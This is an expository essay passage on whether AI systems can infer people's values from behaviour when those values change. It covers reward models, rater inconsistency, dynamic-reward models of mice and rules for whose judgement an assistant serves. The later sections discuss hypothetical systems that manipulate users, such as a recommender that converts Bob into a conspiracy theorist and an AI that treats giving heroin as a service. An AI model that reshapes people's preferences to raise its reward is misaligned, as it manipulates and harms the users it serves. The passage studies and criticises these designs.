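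Chan found this odd, because people often can't tell whether they like durian or coriander until they have tried it. In 2017 he began work on a version in which the person learns her own reward by experience. Stuart Armstrong doubts that there is a complete reward function for her to find. In *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, he suggests that people have a collection of partial models of the world, each with clear preferences in familiar situations. He imagines an AI asking someone what they really want. They say money, and when the AI asks whether they are sure, they say yes. If the AI assumes that people know their own reward, it will start maximising money. If it assumes that they have only partial preferences, it will go on to ask about cases where money doesn't bring its usual benefits, such as being rich in a place where there is nothing to buy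 and everyone despises you.

Armstrong accepts that the assumption does little harm in many circumstances, and the paperclips are a good example. The assumption is least plausible for the decisions that Paul and Callard describe. A student who has never enjoyed a symphony may honestly say that she wants to love music, but she has no complete reward function for the robot to discover.

### How much does "fixed" rule out?

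Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, said that if the reward is constant within an episode (one full run of the game), a person can't start the episode not wanting heroin and end it wanting heroin. Armstrong replied in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* that a constant reward excludes much less than it seems to. People want food when they are hungry and not when they are full, and one reward function can cover both cases by giving food a high value only when they are hungry. In the same way, a single unchanging function could give heroin no value before a person has taken it and a high value afterwards, even though most people would say that the person had changed.

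Shah agreed that a complicated enough reward function can represent any behaviour, but said he had been making a narrower point about whether a robot could manipulate what it learns. Armstrong seems right about the general question. Whether a fixed reward amounts to fixed values depends on what the researcher includes in the state. The assumption is strong and often false if the state includes only the contents of the room. Adding the date or the person's whole history makes every evening a different state, and the assumption then rules out no behaviour, like the function that gives 1 to whatever Nora does next.

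An observer who insists that people know their own reward may have to attribute a very strange reward function to them. Armstrong imagines that most people refuse heroin when first asked and accept it once they have had some, but that a suitably worded question can reverse either answer. A single reward function that justified all of these answers would have to treat the wording of the question as something people care about. A more natural explanation is that the wording misled them, but the observer needs a view about which answers are mistakes to conclude this. Armstrong adds that a powerful AI that settled on the strange function might see giving people heroin as a way of serving them.

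### Changed values or bad planning?

The observer also has to assume something about how people act on what they want. Steinhardt and Evans show how badly a wrong assumption can turn out with the example of Alice, who has nine days to write a paper. Finishing early is slightly better than finishing late, so a rational person would write it on the first day or not at all, but Alice puts it off until the last day.

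They ran the inference with two models of Alice. In the first, she chooses the best option apart from random slips. After six days of delay, an observer using this model is very confident that she doesn't care about the paper. When she writes it on the ninth day, the observer's estimate of how much she cares only rises back to about where it began, because the observer now treats her whole record as mostly random. In the second model, she may also give too much weight to the present, and an observer using it never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

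Alice's behaviour would also fit well with a change in values, where she didn't care about the paper for eight days and began to care on the ninth. Neither model allows for this, since both have one reward throughout. In the story, her values don't change, so an observer who looks for changes in values may find them in a person who only procrastinates.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of behavioural data is enough on its own to tell good planning from bad. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. The observer sees only the policy. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce the policy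 regardless.

Three odd explanations therefore fit anyone perfectly:

- She wants nothing and behaves this way regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and does it.
- She wants the opposite of what she does and always picks the worst option.

Watching her in more environments helps with the older ambiguity but not with this one, because the observer can extend each of these explanations to cover whatever she does next. The observer also can't rule out that acting on the chosen reward would be at least half as bad for her as the worst possible mistake.

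Scientists usually handle this sort of problem by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward. Someone who already has a program for the person's policy needs only a few more lines to turn it into any of the three odd explanations. A sensible explanation needs much more, because it has to specify how strong each bias is. For example, people will pay more for things after thinking of a high number, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both the planner and the reward of the sensible explanation also takes only a few extra lines, so simplicity can't distinguish what she wants from its opposite.

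Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the sensible explanation is longer, and they call this a conjecture. Program length also depends on the programming language. But their basic result doesn't rely on the conjecture or the choice of language, and it seems hard to avoid. Observers need beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People evidently share many of these, since they often agree about when a friend is acting against her own interests.

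The same reasoning applies to whether someone's values have changed. Nora may have loved the cello all along and got better at starting to practise, in which case her planning improved and her reward stayed the same. Or she may have planned equally well throughout and come to want something else. Her twenty evenings fit both accounts, as would any longer record, because an observer can always attribute a change in behaviour to the planner and keep the reward fixed, or do the reverse. So behaviour alone can't show whether her values changed.

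### Pooling in today's reward models

Researchers now seldom infer people's values from a large record of ordinary behaviour. Chan writes that by 2022 the default was to train a reward model on human preferences and then train an AI to score well on it. People see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The developer fits a function *r* that gives each answer a score, and assumes that someone prefers answer *y* to answer *y*′ with probability

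1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*y*′)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, the same formula as for Nora's evenings, with two answers in place of the cello and the television. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the training as logistic regression on differences in reward. It adds that the formula is a convenient approximation to a complex process, and that using it doesn't require believing that human values are a single number.

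The function *r* again appears in every factor of the likelihood, but the factors now come from many people as well as many days. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard methods assume all raters have the same preferences. When they don't, the fitted scores reflect how often each answer wins rather than how much it matters to people on average. Suppose nine raters in ten slightly prefer a short answer, by 0.5, and the tenth strongly prefers a long one, by 9. On average, the raters prefer the long answer by 0.45. But the short answer wins about 56 per cent of comparisons, so a model fitted to the pooled data scores it 0.24 higher.

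Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe a similar problem for a single rater whose judgements depend on her state, such as how distressed she is after hours of reading disturbing material. The reward model fits her average over those states, just as the pooled estimate for Nora averages 20 and 80 per cent to get 50. More data will reduce the error if her states vary at random around her settled view, but not if most of the labels come from people under the same strain. They propose this as a hypothesis and offer no data of their own. Developers would find it hard to check because preference datasets rarely record what raters had been doing beforehand.

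Preferences can also change permanently while a developer is still collecting data. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) observes that standard methods give old comparisons as much weight as new ones and treat any real change as noise in the labels. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, likewise lists "annotator drift" among the common errors in preference data, and recommends calibration exercises and regular audits. These remedies make sense if a rater has become careless, but if she has learned something since she started, calibrating her against her earlier answers would remove the improvement.

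How much raters change is less clear. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched two datasets for cases where the same person had rated very similar material twice. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of 683 cases in one dataset and 240 of 673 in the other. One person rated an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers then examined 44 cases where someone had given the same exchange clearly different ratings. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 25 cases, had made one up on the spot in 14, had misread or misunderstood something in 4, and had a genuine but unsettled view in only one.

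These 44 cases include only large disagreements, and the classification depends on the researchers' reading of each exchange. But it suggests that raters' inconsistency has little to do with changes of character, and that raters often have no stable preference about the answer. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably do have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and pooling should cause few problems there. They find more trouble with judgements about harm, where the inconsistency doesn't just cancel out. More consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher, and leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts.

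Some developers keep only the clear preferences. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days. They were so inconsistent about answers they had called "slightly better" that the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. The sample is small, but the result fits the kidney study, where people also reversed close decisions more often. Dropping close comparisons removes a lot of noise, but it also removes the cases in which, if Chang or Levi is right, people have not yet settled what they value.

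Developers may not notice any of this from their usual tests. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters failed to notice when researchers had swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models trained on unstable labels looked no worse on standard measures. Nora's case suggests one reason pooling is hard to detect. An observer who tested the pooled forecast on a few of her twenty evenings, set aside at random, would find that she practised on about half of them, as forecast. To catch the mistake, the observer would have to test the forecast on evenings later than those used to fit it, as Keswani and colleagues did with kidney decisions.

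## Can the inference be repaired by modelling the change?

An observer who suspects that Nora changed during her twenty evenings can model the change instead of averaging over it. Some researchers keep one reward function for the whole record and assume the person is still learning how to get what she wants. Others let the reward function itself change over time. Either approach can predict behaviour better than the standard model. But the observer has to assume how people learn or how their rewards change, and different assumptions can lead to very different conclusions about the same person.

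### People who are still learning

Giles and Chan found that a learner's choices sometimes reveal more about what she wants than an expert's do, even though the learner makes more mistakes. In their simplest example, someone chooses between two actions. One usually produces an apple and the other a banana, but with probability ε the results swap. An expert, who already knows this, tends to choose the action that usually produces her favourite fruit. The closer ε gets to a half, the less her choice affects what she gets. At exactly a half she has no reason to prefer either action, so the observer learns nothing from her choice.

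A learner judges each action by what it gave her before. If she gets an apple and repeats the action, she probably likes apples, and if she switches, she probably prefers bananas. This evidence is just as good when ε is a half, because she hasn't yet found out that the two actions are equivalent.

Giles and Chan also constructed four reward functions under which a settled person would behave identically, so an observer could never tell from her behaviour which was hers. When they simulated a learner who chose fairly reliably, the observer became almost certain of the right one. But in a simulated five-by-five grid with two rewards and a hole to avoid, learners revealed less than settled agents when both chose reliably, and more when both chose erratically.

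The observer also has to know that the agent is learning. The grid had 25 possible reward functions, each starting with a 4 per cent probability of being the true one. When the observer mistook a learner for a settled agent, or the reverse, the true function's probability was still barely above 4 per cent after 181 runs. Observers who knew that the agent was learning but had the details slightly wrong did much better. In one case, the true function's probability reached at least 20 per cent across a wide range of errors. These agents were all simulations that followed a known learning rule, and Giles and Chan say researchers still need to find out whether real people learn this way.

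### What an observer can learn from a learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues asked what an observer can be certain of learning when a person's reward function stays fixed and only her behaviour improves. They considered two kinds of learner.

A *no-regret* learner is one whose average regret per step shrinks towards zero. Her regret is the difference between what she would have earned by always taking the best action and what she actually earned. If practice is worth 1 to Nora and television 0, her ten evenings of television give her a total regret of 10, or an average of 0.5 over the first twenty evenings. If she practises every evening from then on, her average regret will have fallen to 0.05 by the two hundredth evening.

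The observer can do well here by simply assuming that she likes best whatever she did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an observer who chooses for her on this assumption loses at most 1 more in total reward than she loses through her own mistakes. But the observer may never learn how she ranks the other options. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee learning this ranking, because someone who practises every evening might still be indifferent between all the options. The ranking matters if the cello breaks and someone has to suggest something else for her to do that evening.

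A *Boltzmann* learner follows the usual formula for noisy choice, but applies it to her own estimates of the rewards, which get closer to the truth over time. How often she lapses shows how much she prefers one option to another, so the observer can work out the rewards from the frequency of her choices. The researchers prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero if the learner's estimates improve quickly enough and she keeps choosing every option reasonably often. They conjecture that an observer could also match her choice probabilities with a similarly small error.

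After twenty evenings, Nora has practised ten times and watched television ten times, so the observer's estimate of how much more she likes practice than television is 0. Suppose she goes on practising four evenings in five. After a hundred evenings she will have practised about 74 times, and the estimate will be 1.05. After a thousand it will be 1.35, close to the 1.39 that matches her settled behaviour. So an observer who pools the whole record can eventually come close to the right estimate, provided Nora's behaviour settles.

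The observer would do the same calculation and get the same answer if Nora had disliked the cello until a recital on the tenth evening changed her. The researchers' guarantee concerns a reward function that was there from the start, which the observer has to assume. Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, use the order of events by sampling a learning agent's behaviour at several points in time and estimating its policy at each. But they too look for a single reward function behind all those policies.

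### If the reward can change at every step

Letting the reward function change removes that assumption but creates a worse problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that could explain a given policy when people choose better options more often but not always. In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay use a version of the result for rewards that change over time. If π*ₜ*(*a*|*s*) is the chance that someone takes action *a* in state *s* at time *t*, then this reward function explains her behaviour perfectly:

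*r*ₜ(*s*, *a*) = log πₜ(*a*|*s*) + νₜ(*s*) − γ E[νₜ₊₁(*s*′)].

Here *s*′ is the next state, E means the average over what might happen, and γ is the discount factor. The number νₜ(*s*) is the total she can expect from state *s* onwards, and the observer can set it to anything. So any pattern of behaviour, however erratic, has infinitely many explanations. A single fixed reward function can explain fewer patterns. For example, if every evening puts Nora in the same state and her choice doesn't affect the next state, she must have the same chance of practising each time.

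To get any further, the observer needs to assume a law of change. Different laws lead to different forecasts for Nora, even when they fit her totals of two evenings in the first ten and eight in the next ten:

| Assumed law | What the observer concludes | Chance of practice on evening 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Her reward never changes | She doesn't mind which she does | 50% |
| It changes once, after evening 10 | She preferred television, then the cello | 80% |
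| Her liking for the cello rises by 0.33 every evening | She is still growing fonder of it | 97% |
| It can change in any way at any time | She wanted whatever she did | None |

Under the steady rise, practice is worth 3.1 less than television on the first evening and 3.1 more on the twentieth, so the observer should expect about two evenings of practice in the first ten and eight in the last ten. The observer could compare the two accounts of change by checking whether her evenings of practice cluster at the very end, but twenty evenings are too few to decide between them.

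Shehab, Tercan and Ozay prefer the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, keeping the same reward function until that function can no longer explain the behaviour, then starting a new one. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches when the observer knows the exact chance of each action at each time. They tested it on simulated agents whose rewards switched five times in fifty steps. The algorithm found all five switches from 8 million runs, 3.5 on average from 1 million, and only about one from 200,000. An observer of Nora's twenty evenings has only one run, far fewer than the algorithm had in these tests.

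With too little data, this method finds too few changes, which makes people look more constant than they are. An observer who prefers simple explanations should therefore be careful about concluding that a person's reward is fixed.

### Mice in a maze

Researchers have fitted models with changing rewards mostly to animals, which they can record for hours. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, analysed the behaviour of mice exploring a dark maze with 127 possible positions. Ten mice were short of water and could drink at a port in the maze. Another ten were not short of water and had no port.

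The method describes a mouse's reward with a few "goal maps", which give a number to every position in the maze, and a weight for each map:

*r*ₜ(*s*) = α₁,ₜ*u*₁(*s*) + α₂,ₜ*u*₂(*s*) + …

The maps *u* stay the same while the weights α each change by a small random step every second. These assumptions make the problem manageable. For a twenty-second run, a separate reward for each of the 127 positions at every second would require 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers, while two maps and their weights require (127 + 20) × 2 = 294.

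For the thirsty mice, the researchers found one map that rewarded the water port and another that rewarded the way home. Water mattered most at first, but home mattered more after about six seconds. The other mice had a home map and an "explore" map that rewarded many parts of the maze. In both groups, the changing reward was much better than a fixed one at predicting runs that the researchers had set aside.

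This is good evidence that a mouse's aims change during a visit, but it doesn't show how an individual mouse changed over the night. To get enough data, the researchers pooled about 200 similar runs from each group, so the weights show what mice typically want as a visit goes on. Selecting similar runs also removed roughly the first 25 from each animal. This didn't matter to the researchers, who weren't studying learning, but those early runs might be the most interesting ones for anyone asking whether behaviour shapes character.

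Other researchers think that animals switch between aims instead of drifting. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) reports that models with sudden switches fit several sets of animal data better than models with smooth change. Ke, Wu and colleagues developed this idea in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025), using 238 much longer stretches of behaviour from the thirsty mice. In their model, a mouse is always in one of several hidden modes, each with its own reward function. The chance of changing mode depends on where the mouse is, so by going to the water port it can affect what it will want next.

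The model fitted best with three modes, which the researchers called water, home and explore. In explore mode, a mouse already at the port valued leaving at 1.0 and staying at 0.4, while one elsewhere valued reaching the port at 0.7. This makes sense, because the port gave water at most once every 90 seconds. The full model predicted new data better than versions with a single reward or no memory of the previous position.

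Ke and colleagues also studied mice wandering in an empty arena while equipment measured dopamine, a chemical involved in motivation, in their brains. In two of the modes, the inferred rewards correlated with the dopamine readings at 0.40 and 0.48. This support is only moderate, but it comes from data other than the behaviour used to infer the rewards. Including the previous state in the model made predictions worse for these mice, possibly because of how the researchers had prepared the data.

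In Ke and colleagues' model, the rewards change over the record and are affected by the choice, but the rule for how they change is fixed. The set of modes, the reward function for each and the odds of switching all stay the same. Ashwood and colleagues keep their maps and the typical size of a random step fixed, and in their model the mouse's actions don't affect the weights.

These methods also differ on whether the agent foresees its own changes. The mice in Ashwood and colleagues' model plan at each moment as if their present reward will last, much like Pollak's coffee drinkers. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay's agents know all their future rewards, as Becker and Murphy's smokers do. If Nora is far-sighted and an observer assumes she isn't, the observer could again mistake her investment for enjoyment.

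A thirsty mouse that drinks and then goes home hasn't changed its character. Armstrong's point about hunger applies here, since one fixed reward function could give water a high value only when the mouse is thirsty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, think it generally makes sense not to count the effects of states like thirst, or changes in belief, as changes in reward. They add that current methods for learning rewards from people can't reliably tell these apart from changes in reward. So when an algorithm finds that a reward changed, the observer still has to work out what kind of change it was.

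### Four explanations of Nora's record

At least four kinds of change could explain why Nora practised more in the second ten evenings.

- **Changed taste.** She cared little for music at first and came to care about it more, perhaps because of a recital.
- **Growing skill.** She always valued playing well by the same amount, but she became able to do it.
- **Learning what she liked.** She would have loved the cello all along and needed a few tries to find out.
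- **Aspiration.** She doesn't yet value music as players do, and she practises in order to become someone who does.

All four can produce exactly the same twenty choices. To tell them apart, an observer would need to measure something else, ask her, or change her situation:

| Explanations to separate | Further observation |
|---|---|
| Changed taste or growing skill | Recordings of her playing. If she played no better on the eleventh evening than at the start, skill can't explain the switch. |
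| Changed taste or learning | Notes she made after her first two sessions. If she enjoyed them as much as the later ones, she probably liked the cello from the start. |
| Changed taste or aspiration | What she does on hearing that she must give up the cello for good next week. If she has come to love it, she will play while she can. If she is aspiring, she loses much of her reason to practise. |
| Growing skill or learning | What she does after a year without playing. She will be out of practice but should remember whether she likes it. If she hesitates as she did at first, skill is the better explanation. |
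| Growing skill or aspiration | Whether she would accept a device that corrects her mistakes as she plays. It would suit someone who wants to play well tonight, but an aspirant might refuse it if it kept her from learning what good players hear. |
| Learning or aspiration | What she does after several dull sessions. Someone finding out whether she likes the cello would probably stop, while an aspirant would look for ways to keep herself going. |

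None of these observations is conclusive. After a year away, a far-sighted Nora might start playing again immediately to rebuild her skill, even though she expects the first sessions to be unpleasant. More than one explanation may also be true, since she could begin as an aspirant, get better at playing, and end up with a changed taste.

The methods described so far cover some of the four cases better than others. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model suits the case where Nora is learning what she likes, and models with switching or drifting rewards suit a change in taste. An observer can represent growing skill by including it in the state and keeping the reward fixed. Aspiration is harder to model because the aspirant is trying to change her own reward. In the mouse models, rewards change without the mouse trying to change them.

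### Adding character to the state

A defender of the standard method can reply that a fixed reward function can still account for all of this. The observer can treat Nora's character as part of her situation, like the time of day, and let the reward depend on it. AI researchers call this state augmentation, and Becker did much the same when he put personal capital into the utility function. An evening of practice then has one value when Nora doesn't care about music and another when she does, but the function that assigns both values stays the same.

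Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring a whole history, including the person's values at each point, can be expressed as a single, unchanging reward function. They expand the description of each state to include everything that has happened so far. They then set the reward to zero at every step until the last, when it equals the rule's score for the entire history. The final state and action contain everything needed to calculate that score, so every history gets the same total as before and the same policies are best. The proof holds whether the person's values changed slowly, suddenly or because of her own choices. It doesn't supply the rule, so someone still has to decide whether her earlier or later judgement counts when the two conflict.

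A fixed reward function can describe an agent who changes if the state includes the agent's past. But if the state includes the whole history, the observer can't use it to predict anything, so the observer has to decide which parts of the past matter, as Becker and Murphy did.

Suppose the observer guesses that only the number of practice sessions matters. Then ten sessions should affect Nora the same way whether they take her three weeks or a year. If she spends the summer without her cello and comes home indifferent to it, the guess was wrong, and the observer must add another variable, such as the time since her last session. State augmentation therefore leads to a claim that evidence can contradict, but only because of the limit on what counts as her character.

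### Characters she hasn't reached

The augmented function also has to include values for characters that Nora doesn't have yet. After twenty evenings she has had ten sessions, so her record contains no direct evidence of what she would want after five hundred, or after ten years in an orchestra. The observer can't leave these values blank, because they affect what she does now if she is looking ahead.

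Cao and colleagues' result makes it possible to see how serious this is. Suppose that one evening of practice would turn Nora into a musician for good. Before the change she practises on 20 per cent of evenings, and afterwards on 80 per cent. Let γ be 0.9, and set the total she can expect from television-loving life to 0. The observer can then suppose that the total she can expect from a musician's life is 0, 10 or −10. The formula gives a reward function for each:

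| | Musician's life worth 0 | Worth 10 | Worth −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice, before the change | −1.6 | −10.6 | 7.4 |
| Television, before the change | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Practice, as a musician | −0.2 | 0.8 | −1.2 |
| Television, as a musician | −1.6 | −0.6 | −2.6 |

All three predict the same behaviour. In the middle column, becoming a musician is well worth it but the first session is miserable. In the last column, the first session is delightful but she is worse off afterwards. The observer can't tell from Nora's choices which is true, even after watching her for years before and after the change. Putting her character into the state gives the observer a function that covers both her old and new characters, but the observer still can't tell whether changing was good for her.

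More varied evidence would help. If Nora could practise for one evening without it changing her, she would do so 20 per cent of the time under the first function, almost never under the second and almost always under the third. Cao and colleagues prove that a fixed reward function can be recovered, apart from a constant, by watching someone act in sufficiently different environments or with two different degrees of concern for the future. But the model also has to be right about what Nora expects. If she misjudges a musician's life, her choices will reflect her forecast of it and not what it would be like.

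Carroll and colleagues suggest learning about a character someone hasn't developed by studying other people who have developed it. Researchers would group people by "cognitive state", meaning everything that affects how they judge what happens, and infer a reward function for each group. They would then use records of many people over time to learn how one state leads to another. This would work if different people can share a cognitive state, those states change in the same way in everyone, and the data cover all the states and changes that matter. Some of Carroll's earlier work did something similar in simulation, where the researchers assumed they already knew how a person's preferences affect their choices.

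This could work quite well for a common path. Thousands of people have taken up an instrument as adults, and their experience is probably better evidence about Nora's future than her own first ten sessions. But people who stay with the cello for years may have differed from Nora before they began, just as the German recruits differed from other young men before they joined the army. Researchers also can't observe cognitive states directly, so they have to decide which people to treat as being in the same state.

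### Does this answer the philosophers?

Buchanan, Callard and Chang each argue that some of a person's values don't exist until she has chosen them or worked to acquire them. An augmented reward function assigns a number to "an evening of practice, as a musician" before Nora has become one. Whether this proves their claim wrong depends on what the number describes.

The function could describe what Nora already values, or what she would value if she became a musician. State augmentation needs only the second. "If Nora became a musician, she would love practising" can be true while she still prefers television, just as "if this glass fell, it would break" can be true of an unbroken glass. So Callard can accept the whole function and still say that Nora doesn't yet value music, because the function assigns that value to the musician she has not yet become.

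The model can also handle choices that nothing determines in advance. If Nora might commit herself to music or to accountancy, the observer can give each commitment a probability and include the character that would result from it. Chang could accept this as a description of what happens, but she would add that it leaves out her main point, that Nora gives herself a new reason by committing herself.

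On this question, state augmentation mostly restates the philosophers' claim in mathematical terms. "She acquired a new value" becomes "she moved to a state in which the reward is different". Stuart's objection about the typewriter's buyer also applies, because the new description explains something only if someone could have given it beforehand.

A fair test of the defence is whether an observer can fill in the musician's values before Nora changes, using evidence available at the time, and then use those values to predict what she does. If so, the fixed function is informative about her, and Buchanan's claim that nobody could have known would be wrong in her case, at least as a claim about prediction. This seems achievable for someone learning the cello, because the observer can study many other cellists. It is much less likely for someone who comes to value something that nobody has valued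 before, because the observer has no one else to study.

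## Which values should an assistant serve when the person changes?

Nora would rather watch television tonight, but the musician she could become would be glad she had practised. Even if an AI assistant knew exactly what Nora values now, what she would value as a musician, and how much practice that change would take, this knowledge wouldn't settle what it should suggest.

Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem. A woman with health problems asks her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant must either override the person it is talking to or let down the person who earlier asked for its help. A better description of her values won't resolve this conflict unless it shows that one of the instructions was a mistake.

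### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a model they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has the usual situations and actions, plus a set of outlooks the person might have. Each outlook θ has its own reward function, *R*_θ, and the system's actions can change the person's outlook as well as the situation. Each reward function also scores what happens while the person has a different outlook. People do make such judgments, as when a sober person objects to something they would happily agree to when drunk.

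In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a single function *R* scores every step. Here the designer has to choose an outlook for each step before adding up the scores:

Σₜ *R*_?(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁).

A complete description of the person doesn't settle which of their values an assistant should serve. The choice makes no difference if one course of action is best by every set of values the person could come to have. Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous if no course of action meets that condition.

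In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and leaving him alone returns him to his normal outlook. Normal Bob scores being left alone at 10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once converted, he scores being left alone at −100 and being shown the theories at 100. Over ten steps, the totals depend on who is judging:

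| | Normal Bob judges | Converted Bob judges | Bob judges each step as it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave him alone | 100 | −1,000 | 100 |
| Always show him the theories | −1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |

In the last column, normal Bob scores the first conspiracy theory at −100 and converted Bob scores the other nine at 100 each. Over two steps, showing him the theories would earn 0 and leaving him alone would earn 20. Over three steps, the totals would be 100 and 30. A system that maximises reward as Bob judges it at each moment will therefore convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, although he objects at the start. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over time come close to following this rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment, even if they have changed.

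Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two outlooks and a change that can't be undone. If the changed person could score more per step in the long run than the unchanged person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will always make the change. Suppose an evening is worth at most 6 to Nora now and would be worth 10 to her as a musician. An assistant following this rule would turn her into a musician however miserable the first months were, and it would also make any other change that left her easier to please.

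Bob is satisfied at nine steps out of ten, which someone could cite in defense of the rule. But adding up the scores assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, which requires the common scale that Pettigrew's weights also needed. Normal Bob could also object that he should have scored his conversion at −1,000 because it would last so long. Converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

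Serving only Bob's initial values looks safer, and it works if he starts with his normal outlook. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him the theories. If he returns to normal, it will convert him back over his objections. Asking him regularly what he wants may not help, because the system will have kept him as he was, so he will give the same answer.

Serving a person's initial values can even lead the person to abandon them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves his initial values will encourage him to become one. He will then hate the life, but the assistant will still encourage him to continue.

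### Eight rules for whose judgement counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules an assistant could follow. They find that each one either leads to influence that seems wrong in at least one example or makes the assistant too cautious to be of much use.

| Rule | Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | It favours converting Bob. |
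| Final reward | The person's at the end | It favours converting Bob even if the system acts only once. |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in converted Bob, and it makes the poet miserable. |
| Natural shifts | The judgement the person would have had at each step without the system | It can't help people improve on how they would have developed anyway, and it still pushes the poet into poetry. |
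| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system mustn't alter how their outlook develops | It often permits little except doing nothing. |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, looking one step ahead | It favours clickbait, which pleases people now and disappoints them later. |
| Privileged reward | One chosen outlook throughout | Somebody has to choose the outlook. |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every outlook the person could have | It often permits only doing nothing. |

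The same rule can give a bad result in one case and a good result in another. Real-time reward favours converting Bob, but it leaves the poet alone because he would score his new life so badly. A longer planning horizon also has mixed effects. It gives a system time to benefit from converting Bob, but it lets the system learn that clickbait drives readers away. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

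The last rule is the researchers' own proposal. It allows a policy only if it rates at least as high as doing nothing under every outlook the person could reach. It then excludes any allowed policy if another one rates higher under some outlook and lower under none. This protects everyone the person might become. But if the outlooks can't all accept some form of help, the rule blocks help altogether, and the two Bobs agree about nothing. Doing nothing can also be hard to define. A news feed has to show its readers something, and in the clickbait example the researchers had to pick a somewhat arbitrary default.

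Another example suggests that a ninth rule of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the sofa, and an AI trainer can urge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired she hates being urged, but when she has energy she wants the trainer to urge her even at times when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues give her the same scores as Bob. Many people would want the trainer to urge Diana and the recommender to leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on the scores has to treat them alike.

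One could object that the model leaves out relevant differences. For instance, exercise is good for Diana, and perhaps she signed up for the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that the description is incomplete, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant or get people to express it as scores. The objection seems right about these two cases. Still, somebody has to decide which differences matter, and a general rule was supposed to replace that kind of judgement.

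Adding Bob's outlook to the state doesn't avoid this decision either. A fixed function that scores each step by the outlook Bob has at the time favours converting him, while one that scores every step by normal Bob's outlook favours leaving him alone. Both functions are consistent with a correct account of how Bob changes.

### Learning and other kinds of change

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the problem is easier when people change by learning. Someone who stops wanting a medicine after discovering that it doesn't work is better informed. An assistant can therefore aim for what she would want if she knew more or had thought longer. The film-watcher who discovers thrillers is similar, because there was also a fact to discover.

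People's values can also drift, or people can change them on purpose, for example by practising an art in order to appreciate it. An experience may transform people, or they may adapt their wants to poverty, oppression or an addictive environment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that in these cases the later preferences needn't be better informed or more rational than the earlier ones. Aiming for informed preferences then gives the assistant no reason to favour either set.

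This distinction is useful but often hard to apply, since people such as Paul's prospective parents can learn something and come to care about different things at the same time. An assistant that treats every change as learning will always side with the later self, including the converted Bob, who probably thinks he has learned something.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI system should aim to meet the standards of its role rather than to satisfy preferences. For a general-purpose assistant, this means doing what a good assistant would do. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that what they want in one setting holds in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person understand the options without pretending to know which is best. It lets people's values develop without manipulating them, and it won't help them harm others. It still has to learn each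 user's preferences, but it uses them as information about how to help.

They argue that developers already work this way to some extent. The people who rate a chatbot's answers usually judge whether each answer is helpful, truthful or harmless. These are standards for the job rather than reports of what the raters would enjoy. Developers could similarly train assistants on people's judgements about good assistance.

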